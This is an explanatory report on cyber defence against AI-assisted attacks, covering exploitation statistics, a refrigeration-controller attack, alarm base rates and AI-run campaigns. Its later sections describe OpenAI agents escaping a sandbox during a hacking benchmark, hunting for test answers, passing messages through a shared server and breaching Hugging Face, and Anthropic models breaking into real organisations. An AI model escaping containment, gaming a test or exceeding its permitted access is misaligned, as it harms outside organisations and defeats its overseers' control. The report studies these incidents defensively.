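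Operators can act much faster if they agree on rules in advance. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, an opinion analysis, recommends that large operators decide before an emergency who can order emergency restrictions and which services must stay up. It also proposes measuring the time from a usable warning to a confirmed protection. That seems more useful than measuring the share of patches eventually installed, because a hospital can reach 100 per cent by the end of the quarter after leaving its most exposed server unpatched for two months.

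### How many flaws attackers use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) examines flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

Press accounts of the increase differ because they compare different periods. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent, but the monthly averages it gives imply about 71 per cent. The table uses those averages. Its last row subtracts zero-days from Google's total of exploited flaws, which assumes that the total includes them.

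| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Others (n-days) | 2.5 | 7 | +180% |

The zero-day count jumped to 22 in August 2026, nearly three times the monthly average for 2025. Without August, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten a month, not much above 2025. Annual counts also vary a good deal. Google recorded 90 zero-days in 2025 and 100 in 2023, the highest annual total so far, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 130.

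More than half of the growth came from n-days, which a patch would have stopped. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's analysts think AI may be the reason. They suggest that attackers find it easier to use language models to study patches and published examples than to discover new flaws. The counts fit that explanation but don't establish it, since more disclosures would also give attackers more n-days to choose from without help from AI.

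The disclosure figures need more caution. Automated numbering adds many entries that matter little. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) gives Google's example of about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none of which Google had seen exploited as a zero-day. Epoch AI (2026), which keeps its own count of severe flaws, adds that part of the recent rise may be due to more people looking for flaws. The figures also miss some flaws, because cloud companies often repair their own servers without listing what they fixed.

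As far as Google could tell, attackers were using only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 (0.23 per cent). A company that rushed every patch would therefore make over 400 urgent repairs for each flaw known to be in use. It makes more sense to rush patches for machines that face the internet and for flaws that would let a stranger take control, and to install the rest on the normal schedule. The danger is growing fastest among the worst flaws. Attackers exploited 28 that Google rated high-risk in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

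### The attack on supermarket refrigerators

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers defrosted freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets through the controllers that technicians use to adjust refrigeration remotely. Some units reached 50°C. Stores threw away their fresh and frozen food, and Paris prosecutors opened an investigation that also covers several fires. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, Alsace, lost a combined €270,000 of goods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*.

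Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted about 700 affected stores, according to Eurasia Review. The chains' early figures were lower and not entirely consistent. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) gives at least 300 stores for Intermarché and its sister brand Netto, while an Intermarché spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that 150 of its stores were affected.

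Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026) reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, listed compromised refrigeration controllers from the Danfoss AK-SM and AK-SC series and the Copeland and Dixell XWEB series. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it. Danfoss said most of its affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. No patch was available for those controllers, so the only choices were to replace them or restrict who could reach them.

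Warnings about such controllers were public before the October attack. In May 2025, CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series (Update A)* described flaws in one family of them, and the makers issued new firmware, the software built into the device. In August 2026 the security company Claroty demonstrated that an intruder could switch off the cooling on a Danfoss AK-SM 800A while making the temperature readings look normal. A scan that month found 3,726 of these controllers open to the public internet. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* notes that investigators had identified neither the October attackers nor their way in, and nobody has confirmed that the attackers used any of these flaws.

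CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident response team, told operators to take the management interfaces of their refrigeration equipment off the public internet, whether or not anyone had tampered with them, and to restore remote access only through a protected connection such as a VPN, an encrypted link that requires a login. It also told them to check the configuration, including the defrosting times, and install any available updates. According to menow.fr's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026), restarting the equipment isn't enough. A reset may wipe out the intruder's changes, but if the controller goes back on the internet with the same settings, the intruder can return by the same route.

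This advice protects against attacks by people or AI systems, including attacks that use undiscovered flaws, because a stranger on the internet no longer has anything to connect to. But it only works if people follow it. Eurasia Review reports that a second wave of attacks hit more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries in early November, about three weeks after CERT-FR's alert. The VPN can also fail if it has a flaw of its own or a criminal steals a technician's login.

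Least privilege would limit the damage in that case. A contractor who monitors a freezer needs to read its temperature but may not need the ability to heat it to 50°C. A store could send readings out through a one-way gateway and require someone on site to change the settings, though technicians would then have to visit more often. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would also expose the trick Claroty demonstrated, because the intruder could falsify only the controller's readings.

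### Patching industrial plant

Hasty patches can cause damage where computers control physical equipment. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the office network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the plant's control system. The safety system interpreted the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The same problem can occur at a refinery or waterworks, where restarting a controller may mean stopping the whole process.

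In the 2023 edition of its guidance on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical processes, the US standards institute NIST noted that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and should test changes before making them on a live system. NIST published a draft revision in September 2026, with comments due by 30 November. The draft again stresses the special safety and reliability needs of these systems, according to Eurasia Review. Operators have no legal duty to follow the guidance merely because NIST published it.

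A chemical plant has good reason to test a patch before installing it, even if the test takes a month, but much less reason to leave its control panel on the internet during that time. Closing an outside connection rarely requires restarting the process, although the operator should first check that no safety function depends on the connection. The plant can approve and rehearse the disconnection in advance, then install the patch at the next planned shutdown.

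Some plants will run equipment that no longer receives patches. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells industrial equipment and security services, writes in POWER that many suppliers will concentrate on current products and abandon older ones, leaving operators with a "glut of unsupported software and firmware". He recommends protecting the unsupported equipment with firewalls, segmentation, lists of permitted programs and regular backups of known-safe settings. These measures can keep an old controller in service for some years, but the operator then depends on them entirely, and a mistake in one firewall rule may expose a flaw that the controller's manufacturer will never fix.

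## Monitoring networks and machines

Firewalls and patching don't keep out every intruder, so organisations also watch their networks for signs that one has got in. Larger organisations do this from a *security operations centre*, where analysts decide how to respond to each alarm from the monitoring software. The software examines what an account or machine does, such as trying thousands of passwords, so it can catch a person or an AI agent in the same way.

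### One break-in, from log to response

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research institute at the University of Illinois. It reconstructs a break-in there from November 2021. An attacker found a database server that accepted connections from the internet and had one username with no password. The attacker got in at 03:42 and by 03:44 had downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious.

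Monitoring starts with collecting *logs*, which are records of events such as logins and connections. NCSA used a program called Zeek to watch its network traffic. Its analysts saw the results on one dashboard, together with logs from individual machines. Logs detailed enough to trace an intruder also show what employees do. They also take up a lot of storage, and NCSA deleted its full connection logs after two years.

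The software then compares the logs with known signs of attack, called *signatures*. The first alarm came at 03:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. The break-in itself had raised no alarm. Signatures work only for behaviour that someone has described in advance, so an attacker who logged in and then did nothing might have stayed hidden.

*Anomaly detection* starts instead from a record of what is normal and flags departures from it. Machines at NCSA raised an average of 0.14 alerts in four hours, while the database server raised 1,100 that night. Yang and colleagues compared these figures afterwards, but a program could have done so at the time.

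The next step is *triage*, in which an analyst decides which alarms matter. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and immediately cut the server's connections. About an hour later the team confirmed that one of the files was malicious. That evening the team blocked outside access to the same kind of database on some other servers.

In Schwartau's terms, detection took two minutes and reaction took 3 hours and 27 minutes. The attacker spent that time using the server to guess passwords on other organisations' machines. Such delays are common at night. More attacks on NCSA began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most of the attacks during the working day, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

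NCSA also had an automatic system that blocked outside addresses that matched high-confidence rules. It stopped the same attacker's scan of the institute's other machines that night, and over 19 months it handled 45 per cent of all alerts without an analyst. Automation suits this job because wrongly blocking an unknown outside address usually does little harm, whereas wrongly cutting off a server can stop a research project. The system also worked without identifying the attacker. Yang and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the attacking addresses with enough connections to judge connected at such regular intervals that a program was probably in control.

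### Why most alarms are false

Real attacks make up a tiny share of the events a monitor examines. This share, the *base rate*, determines how far an analyst can trust an alarm. Suppose a company's monitor examines 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

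The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. In the table, *b* and *d* stay fixed while *f* falls. The last column is calculated for an analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed |
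|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | about 104 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% | about 1 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% | under 1 |

The first tenfold cut in false alarms reduces the number of analysts the company needs by more than 90, though 99 alarms in 100 are still false. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more attack every ten days but would not reduce false alarms.

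*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument with a smaller example. A few dozen computers produce a million log records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each. Even if a detector misses nothing, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real, and "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson thinks most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He also cites 1948 advice to burglars to tackle alarm systems during business hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

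If a wave of AI-run attacks raised the number of malicious events the company faced from 10 a day to 100, still only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, and its analysts would have 10,000 false ones to examine each day.

The company could make its detector stricter, but then it would miss more attacks. It could also wait for two warning signs before raising an alarm. If each sign wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events, and the errors are independent, they will both flag the same harmless event only 0.0001 per cent of the time, or 10 events a day. Detection falls from 99 to 98 per cent. In practice the errors are rarely independent. A nightly backup moves a lot of data at an odd hour, so it sets off both a volume rule and a timing rule.

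NCSA's network monitoring raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and only 1,114 of them, less than 0.01 per cent, came from successful attacks. The database break-in accounted for 1,101 of those. Another successful attack, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, triggered a single alert on a day with almost 25,000 others.

About 27 per cent of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and Yang and colleagues could not explain another 24 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. For example, security firms working with the institute tested its defences, and their tests looked like attacks. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because they were not detection errors. Analysts need to know about the tests, but often nobody has told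 them. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Analysts may never write down much of what they know about their own network. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right about 83 per cent of them but could rarely give a correct reason, which would make it hard to pass their skill on to a new colleague or to an AI system that does triage.

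Monitors also miss attacks. Four of the 11 successful attacks on NCSA between 2018 and 2022 raised no useful network alert, and the institute learned of them from the account owners or from other people and tools. All four began with a stolen account. NCSA is an open research network where logins from all over the world are normal, so a bank with stricter rules might notice more attacks like these.

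### Why unusual behaviour is a weak sign of attack

Anomaly detection could in principle catch attacks that signatures miss, including new techniques and the use of stolen accounts, but it has mostly disappointed. The anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times too high for his example. Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many machine-learning anomaly detectors while network operators used so few.

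Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at spotting things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from millions of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns only from ordinary traffic and has to treat anything else as suspect. But ordinary traffic varies enormously, and a machine can send 40 times its usual amount of data because someone is uploading a film. The detector flags the change in volume, and an analyst still has to find out what caused it. Mistakes also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous.

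An intruder can also change what a detector treats as normal. If the detector keeps updating its record of normal behaviour, an intruder who copies 5 per cent more data each day will be copying about 19 times the original amount after two months, without any sudden jump.

Sommer and Paxson still recommended the method, but only for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, sounds more enthusiastic in *M-Trends 2026*. He urges defenders to rely less on fixed signs such as known malicious addresses, because attackers change them quickly. But the uses he suggests are also fairly narrow: unauthorised access to edge devices, unusual bulk requests for data and suspicious use of the tokens that connect one online service to another. The method should work best on machines with predictable routines. For example, if a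 refrigeration controller connects to the same two computers all year, a connection to a third is worth investigating.

### Decoys

A *decoy*, or honeypot, is a machine, file or password that exists only to attract intruders, so nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. A hospital might set up a server called "payroll-archive" with nothing useful on it, or leave a false password in a settings file and raise an alarm if anyone tries it.

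Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because so few harmless events trigger them. If staff blundered into the hospital's decoy server five times a year and an intruder touched it once, one alarm in six would be real, compared with one in 1,000 for the monitor in the earlier example. But the hospital's own security scanner would set off the decoy every night unless someone configured the alarm to ignore it. A decoy also raises no alarm if the intruder never touches it, and a careful intruder may recognise it as a fake.

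A decoy open to the internet can identify hostile addresses. Strangers scan it all day, so an alarm doesn't mean that anyone has broken into the owner's network. GreyNoise, a security company, runs a worldwide network of such decoys and studies the attackers they attract. GreyNoise says it had been tracking one address since early July 2026 for attacks on equipment from several makers when, on 31 August, an attacker began using that address to prepare an AI-run campaign against print-management software. Organisations that had blocked the address in July would have had some protection, but the attacker also used a second address.

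### How long intruders go unnoticed

*Dwell time* is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). That is still far below the median of 146 days that the security site Fixed Intel gives for 2015.

Better monitoring probably explains only part of the improvement, because criminals who encrypt files for ransom announce themselves. In 2025 the victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, the attackers told them 44 per cent of the time. The dwell-time figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true dwell times are probably longer.

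Intruders who want to stay hidden often manage it for months. The median time before discovery was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so have genuine logins. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets attackers return to a network, lasted 393 days on average. The attackers put it on network appliances that can't run the usual monitoring software. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a 393-day intrusion, the record of how it began has been gone for about ten months. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for longer and immediately sending copies to a separate central store, where an intruder on the original machine can't erase them.

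Other attackers move too fast for a person to respond. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which might steal data or demand a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Mandiant therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

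A security team that gets 10,000 false alarms a day can't respond urgently to each one by hand, but it can automate the responses that do little damage when they are wrong. Disconnecting an office laptop for an hour is a nuisance, and a company may accept dozens of such mistakes a week to stop one real attack. A hospital would be reckless to automatically disconnect the server that carries alarms from its intensive care ward.

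### What counts as normal when staff use AI agents

An AI *agent* is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or the commands on a user's computer, to carry out tasks. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that some agents can run any command as the user, and that the same request may produce different behaviour each time. Both facts make an agent's activity hard to tell from an intruder's.

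Suppose an accountant asks her agent to find every contract with a former supplier. At two in the morning, it lists the shared folders, opens 4,000 files, tries a database she has never used and installs a program to read an old file format. The logs record all this under her account. A thief with her password might leave nearly the same trail, and a system that compares activity with her past behaviour would flag both. If the company raises the alarm threshold to stop flagging agents, the thief becomes harder to detect too. The agent might also open the hospital-style decoy folder described above, since it has no reason to think the folder is fake.

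Agents could also cause more alarms by doing more. If they raised the company's daily events from 10 million to 50 million and the false positive rate stayed at 0.1 per cent, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to 50,000. NCSA had a small version of this problem before anyone there had AI agents, when other departments ran web crawlers and scanners without telling the security team.

Intruders can also use the victim's own AI tools. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, a malicious program that looked for an AI command-line tool on the infected machine and used it to search for access keys. A monitoring rule that ignored everything the approved AI tool did would have missed that search. Mandiant advises companies to establish how such tools are normally used and to watch for unusual prompts and for data leaving through the tools.

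A more promising approach is to apply least privilege to agents, giving each one its own account and recording who started it. The monitor can then check whether the agent stayed within its task, which is easier than judging whether it behaved like an accountant. If the contract-finding agent is allowed to read one archive and nothing else, its attempt to open the payroll database should trigger an alarm, whether the cause is a thief, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake. However, the company has to define the permissions in advance, and people often use agents because they don't yet know what a job will involve.

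### The monitoring tool's own access

Software that watches for attacks on a computer needs extensive access to it. Many such tools run partly in the operating system's kernel, where they can monitor other programs and are harder for malicious software to disable. A bug in their kernel code can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon monitoring software a faulty update containing new instructions for recognising attacks. One instruction referred to a 21st input value, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of the list in memory and crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tool for checking updates was also written for 21 values, so it did not catch the mismatch, and that no test covered an instruction that used the 21st.

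The crash occurred in the Windows kernel, so it stopped the computers entirely. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. About 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The repairs included a check on the number of inputs and another to stop the program reading past the end of the input list (The Hacker News, 2024).

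Nobody attacked CrowdStrike, and the company says in *Tech Analysis* (2024) that an attacker could not have used the bug to take over a machine. But an attacker who gains control of a monitoring company's updates can do more than crash computers. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring program. About 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates.

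Trying each update on a few machines first would have contained the CrowdStrike accident, but it is less reliable against an attack like this. A delay of a few hours might not expose a backdoor designed to stay inactive for two weeks, like the one in Orion. The delay also leaves the other customers without the new instructions, which puts them at greater risk when attackers are already using the technique the update describes.

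## How ordinary defences fared against AI-run attacks

Most of the results so far come from attacks by people. During 2026, security companies and AI developers also published detailed accounts of attacks carried out mostly by AI agents. Ordinary controls stopped or slowed the agents in some places, but in others the controls were missing or nobody acted on the alarms.

### The PaperCut campaign

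PaperCut is software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that together let a stranger on the internet run commands on the print server.

Four days later, at 14:44 UTC on 31 August, an attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded the maker's advisory and the versions of the program from before and after the patch. GreyNoise says the attacker probably spoke Russian and used hundreds of AI agents, running a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The agents compared the two versions, wrote an exploit and practised on a small test network. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, they broke into the first real victim, in Australia. About two hours later they controlled the victim's whole network.

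The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 PaperCut installations, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations running them, in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the installations, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

Prompt patching would have protected most of these victims. Britain's deadline for patching internet-facing services, five days from the advisory, would have fallen on 1 September, the day the main campaign began. The agents had entered more than 223 systems by the end of that day and reached the rest, nearly half the total, on 2 September, so even an owner who patched on the evening of the fifth day had a fair chance of escaping. Taking the print server off the internet would have stopped this attacker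 even without the patch. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a security company's report on the same campaign, recommends allowing connections only from trusted addresses or through a VPN.

A *web application firewall* inspects requests to a website and rejects those that look like attacks. On 1 September the agents attacked a PaperCut server behind Cloudflare's web application firewall and failed. GreyNoise describes only this case. Nobody has published how many targets had such a firewall, so there is no way to work out how often one would have helped.

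Security software on the victims' machines also slowed the campaign but did not end it. Blackpoint discovered the campaign after containing an attack on a PaperCut server, then found the attacker's working files in a folder left open to the internet. According to those files, security software had blocked some of the helper programs the agents tried to run. The attacker then switched to a method that copied much less data.

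A security team would have had little time to respond. When the agents took over a whole network, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes from first access, and seven minutes at one American high school. Analysts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications took 3 hours and 27 minutes to react to a night-time break-in in 2021, so even the slowest of these takeovers would have been over before they acted.

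GreyNoise and Blackpoint differ over how much of the campaign the agents carried out alone. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* quotes GreyNoise's researchers as saying that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint stresses that a person was giving the instructions and says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. Both accounts are compatible with a person choosing the goal and agents doing nearly all the work, and the patch would have blocked the attack whether a person or an agent carried it out.

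### Why so few networks fell completely

The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those identified. GreyNoise says the attacker did not follow up on every victim at once, and that for some, days passed between the first break-in and the takeover only because the attacker had done nothing. When GreyNoise's observations ended, the attacker still had access to many victims, and the agents had collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 installations and deeper system secrets from 147. The low takeover rate therefore does not show that hardening protected the other 97 per cent.

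A fair success rate would be the number of takeovers divided by the number of networks the agents seriously tried to take over, but nobody outside the operation knows how many they tried. The rate would be 60 per cent if they tried 20 networks and 3 per cent if they tried all 395.

The attacker's files do include a list of 291 failed attempts from 1 September, grouped by cause. Blackpoint published the totals.

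| Where the attempt failed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran, but the expected result never appeared | 161 |
| Commands ran, but creating an administrator account failed | 60 |
| PaperCut did not accept the changed settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

In 19 of the 60 cases in the second row, Windows refused permission, as it should when a program runs with limited rights. At least 17 other servers could not reach the network's central directory of accounts. Seven were not running Windows, so the agents' Windows commands did nothing. Least privilege is therefore a likely explanation for only 19 of the 291 failures, about 7 per cent. Patches, firewalls or segmentation may explain some of the others, but the list is not enough to confirm that.

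Many of the failures were also temporary. The attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and return to the unfinished ones for up to 100 rounds. When the agents discovered that some servers accepted only encrypted connections, they changed the code and completed eight more break-ins. Accidental obstacles, such as an unusual setting, protected a server only until the agents wrote code to get round them.

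The 12 takeovers say more about hardening than the failures do, because GreyNoise could see how the agents managed them. They used three routes:

- Some print servers held the login details of powerful accounts, and the agents copied them.
- Some victims had never patched two Windows flaws disclosed in 2021.
- Some ran PaperCut on the machine that controls everyone's accounts, or under an account with full control of the network, so the agents simply gave themselves the same rights.

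Each route depended on a weakness that a routine security audit should find. PaperCut's default settings made the attacks worse because they give the program the highest rights on a Windows machine. A print server does not need control of a school's entire network, and applying least privilege would have blocked the third route.

### Noisy attackers

In November 2026, Google's analysts reported that they had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a person in the loop. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* notes that Google's report for the third quarter had still found no fully autonomous attacks in use.

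Google's analysts found exploit_agent, the framework that turns newly released patches into attacks, on a server that its operator had left exposed, together with data stolen from victims. The framework was connected to several AI models, some of them running on the operator's own machines. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One of the files contained a comment calling the system a "pilot". The discovery shows that somebody has built such a system, but one server reveals little about how often the system succeeds or how it would do against a well-defended website.

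Google's analysts add that such agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", Help Net Security reports. The frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. These traces should help network monitoring, provided a person or an automated system responds in time. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

Some AI-run attacks already avoid checks against lists of known hostile addresses. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the victim's own legitimate internet addresses, and the AI agents switched between them automatically, so such a list would have been nearly useless. Monitoring for unusual traffic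 volumes might have exposed the campaign, and so might a limit on how many new connections the organisation's cloud account could open.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day flaw that criminals had probably found with AI and planned to exploit on a large scale. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, but they still needed a valid password. Google's analysts found the exploit and alerted the tool's maker, and this may have prevented the attack.

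Simulated networks allow more controlled tests, but they have mostly been used to measure attacks without any defence. The UK's AI Security Institute had no active defenders in its 32-step test of Claude Mythos Preview, so the model faced no penalty for activity that could have set off alarms. On a monitored network, an analyst or an automatic rule might have stopped it at step 5, or missed it completely. A better test would run the same attack with monitoring switched on and record how far the model had got by the first alarm and by the time someone stopped it.

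### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack it. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the agents looked for answers outside the test and guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

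OpenAI ran the agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. On 9 July an agent that had gained control of its machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and the network blocked it. But all the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages and could fetch files from outside, and many of them used the same login for it. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this server to reach the internet, and also used it to leave each other messages.

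OpenAI's monitoring software raised three alarms that could have exposed the problem.

| Date | What set off the alarm | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package server had stopped working | Staff found intruders' accounts on it, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about |
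| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff stopped the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alarm on 27 June was correct, and the responders traced it to the right source within the company. They also noticed that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they wrongly decided that the test could continue. A security team that runs hacking tests expects to see hacking, so the on-call staff had to judge whether this test had gone too far. A written rule to stop any test that leaves its sandbox would have spared them that judgement.

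After the alarm on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared login. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and early the next morning agents reached the internet again through the same server, having found another way to misuse it. On 20 July OpenAI cut off the sandboxes' access to the server, which closed the route regardless of how many flaws the server still had. It later removed the server from that environment.

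An attack on OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring software's credentials, and took control of a host machine. OpenAI's staff connected these events with Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

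OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is its own assessment, made in hindsight. Only a company that can read an agent's reasoning can use this model-side safeguard. Hugging Face had to rely on evidence of what the agents did to its servers.

### What Hugging Face noticed and contained

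The agents first got information out of Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, using a dataset written to mislead the software that processed it. By 05:04 UTC they had credentials, but they could not run commands until 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator control over several groups of servers.

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". An AI system that sorts the company's alarms had linked several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its procedures so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

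According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems and rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one route. Hugging Face removed them the same way it would have removed a person, by fixing the flaws in its data processing, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials.

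Some controls had worked before then. One agent took over a server, but the server's credentials did not let it read stored secrets or list what was running elsewhere. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog post, says that a list of permitted connections kept the agents out of a database, and that a rule on what the company's build system could run blocked a malicious script. The agents also proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change never went into use.

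Other agents found more powerful credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes one shared credential with full administrator rights. The agents also found a key to Hugging Face's VPN and used it to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. From there they could download four private code repositories that the network's restrictions would otherwise have protected. Hugging Face had stored the VPN key where an intruder on the servers could read it, so one break-in defeated both layers of defence.

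The harm to customers was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seem to contain test material. This was probably more because of what the agents were looking for than because of Hugging Face's defences. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access could have copied or destroyed far more.

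Elastic, which sells monitoring software, says its existing rules watch for behaviour like that seen at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents stole credentials and moved from server to server much as human intruders do. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack afterwards, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI had a working rule on 27 June and still let the test continue.

Anthropic disclosed a related failure on 30 July 2026. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A sandbox protects outsiders only if its restrictions are switched on. Staff can check this before each test by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. OpenAI is now adding automatic probes that regularly test the controls on its own systems.

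### How far the cases can be trusted

Researchers learned about several of these campaigns because the attackers were careless. The PaperCut attacker left a folder open to the internet, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server open. Google found another exposed server attackers were using to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets. In a campaign Unit 42 described in July 2026, the AI agent itself mistakenly published the operation's files by starting a file server in its own home directory, as UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains.

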